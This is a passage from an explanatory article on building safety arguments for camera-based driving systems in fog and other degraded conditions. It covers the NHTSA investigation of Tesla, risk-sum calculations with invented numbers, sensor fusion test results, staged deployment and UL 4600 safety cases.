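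A timeline that Digital Trends compiled after a crash on 13 October 2026 lists neither a recall from this investigation nor its closure. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would typically be finished by September 2027.

A recall would probably be another software update, and Tesla's earlier recall suggests that an update may not be enough. In December 2023 the company updated about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. Four months later, after crashes in updated cars, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Tesla can show within weeks that nearly every car has received an update, but measuring whether the update prevents crashes in fog takes many miles of driving in fog.

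## How can the two kinds of evidence be joined in one safety argument?

NHTSA asked Tesla for detection distances, monitor errors and mileage, but such figures don't yet give a failure rate. To get one, an engineer has to combine how often each condition occurs, how often the monitor recognises it and how often the controller fails in it. Envelope coverage and distribution-shift testing supply different parts of that calculation:

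| | Envelope coverage | Distribution-shift testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | The system meets its requirement throughout a stated set of conditions | Performance falls by a measured amount when a named degradation reaches a given severity |
| Assumptions | The listed quantities determine behaviour, results hold between tested points, and something keeps the system inside the limits | The degraded test images resemble what the camera records in use |
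| Evidence | A list of conditions with limits, at least one test in every cell, and records of how often each condition occurs | Scores on the same scenes at rising severity, checked against recordings in real weather |
| What it misses | Factors missing from the list, and failures between the tests in a cell | How often each severity occurs, and degradations that no tester applied |
| What would refute it | More failures inside the envelope than the claim allows | Much worse scores in real weather of the same measured severity |

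One failure is seldom enough to refute a claim about a rate. If the claim allows one failure per 10,000 hours of fog, a single failure in that time is consistent with it. Five failures would be strong evidence against it, because five or more would occur less than 0.4 percent of the time at the allowed rate.

Coverage work produces the list of conditions, and weather records show what share of hours each condition accounts for. Severity curves show where the network's performance drops, and closed-loop tests are then needed to convert the network's errors into failures per hour.

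### Adding up the risk

For each listed condition, the calculation needs four numbers:

- s, the condition's share of operating hours
- d, the chance that the monitor detects it in time for the fallback to work
- f, the failure rate per hour if the monitor doesn't detect it
- g, the failure rate per hour under the fallback

The total failure rate is then:

R = Σ s[(1 − d)f + dg] + uh

Here u is the share of hours spent in unlisted conditions, and h is the failure rate in those hours. The example below uses invented numbers. Dense fog has s = 0.001, d = 0.95, f = 0.01 and g = 0.0001.

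| Condition | Calculation | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Assumed as a total | 0.1 |
| Dense fog | 0.001 × (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001) | 0.6 |
| Unlisted conditions | 0.0001 × 0.01 | 1.0 |
| All | | 1.7 |

Unlisted conditions make up only 0.01 percent of the hours but cause 59 percent of the failures. A perfect fog monitor would lower the fog contribution to 0.1 and the total to 1.2. Further work on fog could then lower the total by only about 0.1.

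The value of f is easy to get wrong because it applies only to the hours in which the monitor misses the fog. Suppose the controller without a monitor averages 0.01 failures per hour across all dense fog, and half of those failures fall in the 5 percent of foggy hours that the monitor misses. The failure rate in the missed hours is then 0.1 per hour, and fog contributes 5.1 failures per million hours instead of 0.6. Failures could easily cluster this way if the same faint images cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

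The sum should also include false alarms. If the monitor triggers the fallback in 1 percent of clear hours, and slowing down is as risky in clear weather as in fog, false alarms add one failure per million hours, which is ten times the assumed rate for clear weather.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

Weather stations and the fleet's own visibility readings can supply s for fog. For dirt on the lens, the operator would have to inspect cars or review their recordings.

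The detection rate d comes from recordings in which someone has marked the fog. Each condition needs its own value of d, because a monitor that works in heavy fog can fail under blur, as Dario and colleagues found on runway images.

Shift tests give an estimate of the visibility at which f starts to rise, and staged encounters on a test track can then measure it. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.01 takes 300 failure-free hours of fog, which is feasible. Showing that g is below 0.0001 takes 30,000 failure-free hours of driving under the fallback, so in practice the evidence for g will come mostly from calculations of braking distances and of how the traffic behind reacts.

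A developer can set a limit on u by counting how often new conditions appear in a log after the list is closed. A limit of 0.0001 requires 30,000 further logged hours without a new condition, and it covers only conditions that a reviewer would notice.

The failure rate in unlisted conditions, h, has the weakest support, because nobody can test a condition before thinking of it. A developer could instead withhold a known condition from training and test the network on it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. One network, trained only on afternoon images, had an average squared error of 3.3 in the afternoon, 3.9 in the morning and 3.3 under cloud, but 68.9 at night. A developer who had withheld only morning and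 cloudy images would have concluded that unfamiliar light does little harm.

Millions of hours of operation can set a limit on the product uh without separate values for u and h. Three million hours without a failure from an unlisted cause would show that such failures occur less than once per million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months, provided the software stays the same.

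### Narrower conditions and lower speed

A developer can also reduce the risk itself. If an operator keeps its cars parked when fog is forecast, and so avoids 90 percent of the foggy hours, the fog contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.06 failures per million hours. The total falls only to about 1.2, because avoiding fog does not reduce the risk from unlisted conditions. Restricting the cars to a few fixed routes might help more, since engineers can drive those routes beforehand and look for misleading reflections or strips of tar.

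Lower speed helps even when nobody knows what has degraded the image. In the earlier stopping example, a car at 30 m/s had to detect an obstacle that kept only 7 percent of its contrast. At 15 m/s in the same fog, the obstacle keeps about 45 percent at the car's stopping distance. Smoke of the same density would have the same effect, so driving slowly can lower h as well as f. Halving the speed also cuts the energy of any impact to a quarter.

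But a trip at half the speed takes twice as long, so the failure rate per hour has to fall by more than half before the trip becomes safer. Slow cars can also endanger the traffic behind them, as the fog examples showed.

### A second sensor of a different kind

Adding cameras protects against the failure of one camera, but not against fog or darkness, which can affect all of them at once. The hypothetical runway system designed by Paul and colleagues has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own neural network through a filter that blocks unusual images. If fog or darkness makes all three filters block the image, the aircraft has no position estimate. If the filters let the images through, all three networks may be wrong at once. Paul and colleagues class both outcomes as catastrophic, so adjusting the filters reduces one danger but increases the other.

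A radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) doesn't depend on daylight. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 percent of obstacles independently, both miss the same obstacle in 1 of 10,000 cases. But if a tenth of the camera's misses come from wet snow that also covers the radar, both sensors miss about 11 obstacles in 10,000, which is 11 times as many as when their failures are independent.

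Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults by cause. Their list shows which causes are shared:

- Fog degrades cameras and lidar. Radar is largely resistant to it.
- Rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt on the sensor's cover can degrade all three.
- Glare affects cameras, while signals from other vehicles' sensors can interfere with lidar and radar.

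They also published software that imitates 94 faults in recordings, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each has four levels of severity and can appear in bursts, so a tester could degrade two sensors over the same stretch of road.

Results from real weather are mixed. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used K-Radar, a set of 58 driving sequences recorded with a camera, lidar and 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. They started with two detectors that used only lidar and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF, then added a camera in different ways. The table gives average precision for detecting cars as viewed from above, on a scale from 0 to 100.

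| Detector and sensors | Fog | Camera image clear | Camera image fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 89.7 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added by ordinary training | 89.4 | 81.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera added with reliability estimates | 93.9 | 80.4 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 81.8 | 68.8 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added by ordinary training | 75.8 | 69.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added with reliability estimates | 82.3 | 72.2 | 38.4 |

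The fog scores are higher than those with a clear camera image, probably because the fog sequences contain easier scenes. Comparing detectors within a column is therefore safer than comparing one detector across columns.

The last column covers sequences in which snow, rain or fog hid the whole camera image. In these, adding the camera by ordinary training made both detectors worse, as Tesla said radar did to its cameras. The detectors without a camera, which a hidden image can't affect, also scored far lower here than in sequences with a clear image. Different scenes may explain part of the drop, since only nine sequences had a fully hidden image. But Park and colleagues note that severe weather also reduces lidar and radar returns, so both sensors were probably weakest when the camera was useless.

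When Park and colleagues added lidar to CRN, a detector that combines camera and radar, its score in fog rose from 66.3 to 87.1. A developer who rejected lidar because fog scatters laser light would have missed this large improvement.

The reliability estimates work much like a monitor inside the detector. The network gives each part of the image a value R between 0 and 1, and multiplies the camera's contribution there by 0.2 + 0.8R, so a part with R = 0 still keeps a fifth of its influence. To train these estimates, Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clean, partly hidden or fully hidden. Without those labels, the same mechanism lowered L4DR's overall score from 78.6 to 76.4. The method therefore depends on examples of degraded images, and nobody has shown that it would detect degradation from a cause absent from those examples.

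Combined systems differ by design in how much they depend on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that combine camera and radar. Moderate changes to the camera image severely degraded the results, while changes to the radar data had much smaller effects. The changes were simulated attacks rather than weather, but they show that a system with a working radar can still fail when its camera image is degraded.

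*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) reports the opposite for a detector that uses a camera and lidar. The detector still found most objects when simulated obstructions covered the camera, but did much worse without lidar. The camera test is too favourable to represent fog because the lidar stayed clean, whereas fog degrades both sensors.

Possenti and colleagues point out that combining sensors can compensate for a degraded one without identifying it. A car could drive for weeks with a dirty camera and nobody would notice, because its radar makes up for the loss. If the radar then fails, the car has no working backup. Each sensor therefore needs its own monitor, even if the combined output looks normal.

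### Releasing the system in stages

Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Only large-scale operation can show with high confidence that a self-driving car is safe, but a developer should have that confidence before operating at large scale. Their example is a programme with 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road tests. A danger that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the road tests.

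They propose that the developer show before release that the expected risk is acceptable, while admitting that the true risk could be higher. A small pilot fleet then reduces the uncertainty. In the invented example, 100 cars driving 2,000 hours each would have 0.34 failures on average if the estimate of 1.7 per million hours is right, and 3.4 if the true rate is ten times higher. Three or more failures would be strong evidence against the estimate, since the chance of that at the estimated rate is only about 0.5 percent. At the higher rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars would have about 3,400 failures over the same period.

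A pilot without failures is weaker evidence because it shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 15 per million hours, a limit nine times the estimate.

Near misses give faster feedback. If they are 100 times as common as failures, the pilot fleet should record about 34 at the estimated rate, enough to detect a doubling. But a camera that never detects a pedestrian in fog also can't record that the car nearly hit one, so the operator needs another source, such as a radar log or reports from people on the road.

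Koopman and Wagner warn developers against starting with low standards and relying on later updates to fix the problems. Waiting for several fatal crashes before acting would also defeat the purpose of a pilot. The approach depends on the company investigating near misses, which a regulator may find hard to verify from outside.

### What a UL 4600 safety case records

UL 4600 is a US standard for building and judging a safety case. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition, and the third added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases have since become a best practice for measuring and managing the safety of autonomous vehicles.

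UL's standard *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It excludes a human driver's vigilance and ability to take over, so it can't be used to determine whether a supervised system such as Tesla's alerts its driver early enough.

A UL 4600 safety case consists of claims, the argument that connects them, and evidence for each. The risk sum fits this form well. The main claim would be a limit on the total failure rate, with a separate claim below it for each number. The developer also sets safety performance indicators, which are measurements in service that test the case. Edge Case Research (2020), a company that Wagner and Koopman worked for, gives checking whether the safety case's assumptions are true as one of their uses. For the invented example, the indicators might be:

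| Claim in the safety case | Finding in service that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Dense fog fills at most 0.1 percent of hours | The cars' visibility readings give a larger share |
| The monitor detects at least 95 percent of dense fog in time | Engineers find that more than 1 in 20 foggy hours had no timely alarm |
| Slow driving in fog fails at most once per 10,000 hours | Drivers behind brake hard more often than the calculations predicted |
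| Unlisted conditions fill at most 0.01 percent of hours | Reviewers find new conditions in more than 1 of 10,000 sampled hours |

The operator can act on such findings before a crash happens. If the cars record dense fog in 0.3 percent of hours, the fog contribution triples to 1.8 failures per million hours, and the operator could restrict driving in fog that week.

UL expects the developer to base the safety argument on analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests, both for the first vehicle and for each software update. If an update retrains the network, the fog share stays valid, but the developer has to establish f and d again.

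Paul and colleagues build a comparable argument for aircraft. It rests on three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as another route to approval: the specification describes what the users need, the system meets it in foreseeable conditions, and anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. Limiting the second property to foreseeable conditions makes the argument manageable but largely excludes unlisted conditions.

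### Guesses that look like measurements

The main objection to such a safety case is that it can make guesses look like measurements. The example's total of 1.7 failures per million hours appears precise, but most of it comes from u and h, two numbers with no evidence behind them. If u could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.001 and h anywhere from 0.001 to 1, unlisted conditions would contribute between 0.01 and 1,000 failures per million hours.

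A developer under pressure can also choose the guess that gives the desired result. If the target were one failure per million hours, lowering h from 0.01 to 0.001 would reduce the total to 0.8, and no existing test could show that the lower value was wrong.

UL 4600 offers limited protection against this. According to Underwriters Laboratories, it sets no acceptable level of risk, so the developer chooses the target. It requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor may work for the developer and mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable. A guess with a proper reference could pass such a check. The developer also doesn't have to publish the safety case, so outsiders may never see which numbers were guesses.

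The objection is a good reason not to treat the total as a measured failure rate, but leaving the numbers out would not remove the guesses. A developer who approves a car after testing only listed conditions has in effect assumed that unlisted ones add nothing to the total. Writing down u and h at least lets an assessor ask where they came from.

The sum is more useful when the developer works backwards from a target. If the target is two failures per million hours, and clear weather and fog account for 0.7, that leaves 1.3 for unlisted conditions. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 2.3 million hours without a failure from unlisted conditions to show that they contribute less than 1.3. The pilot fleet's 200,000 hours are less than a tenth of that.
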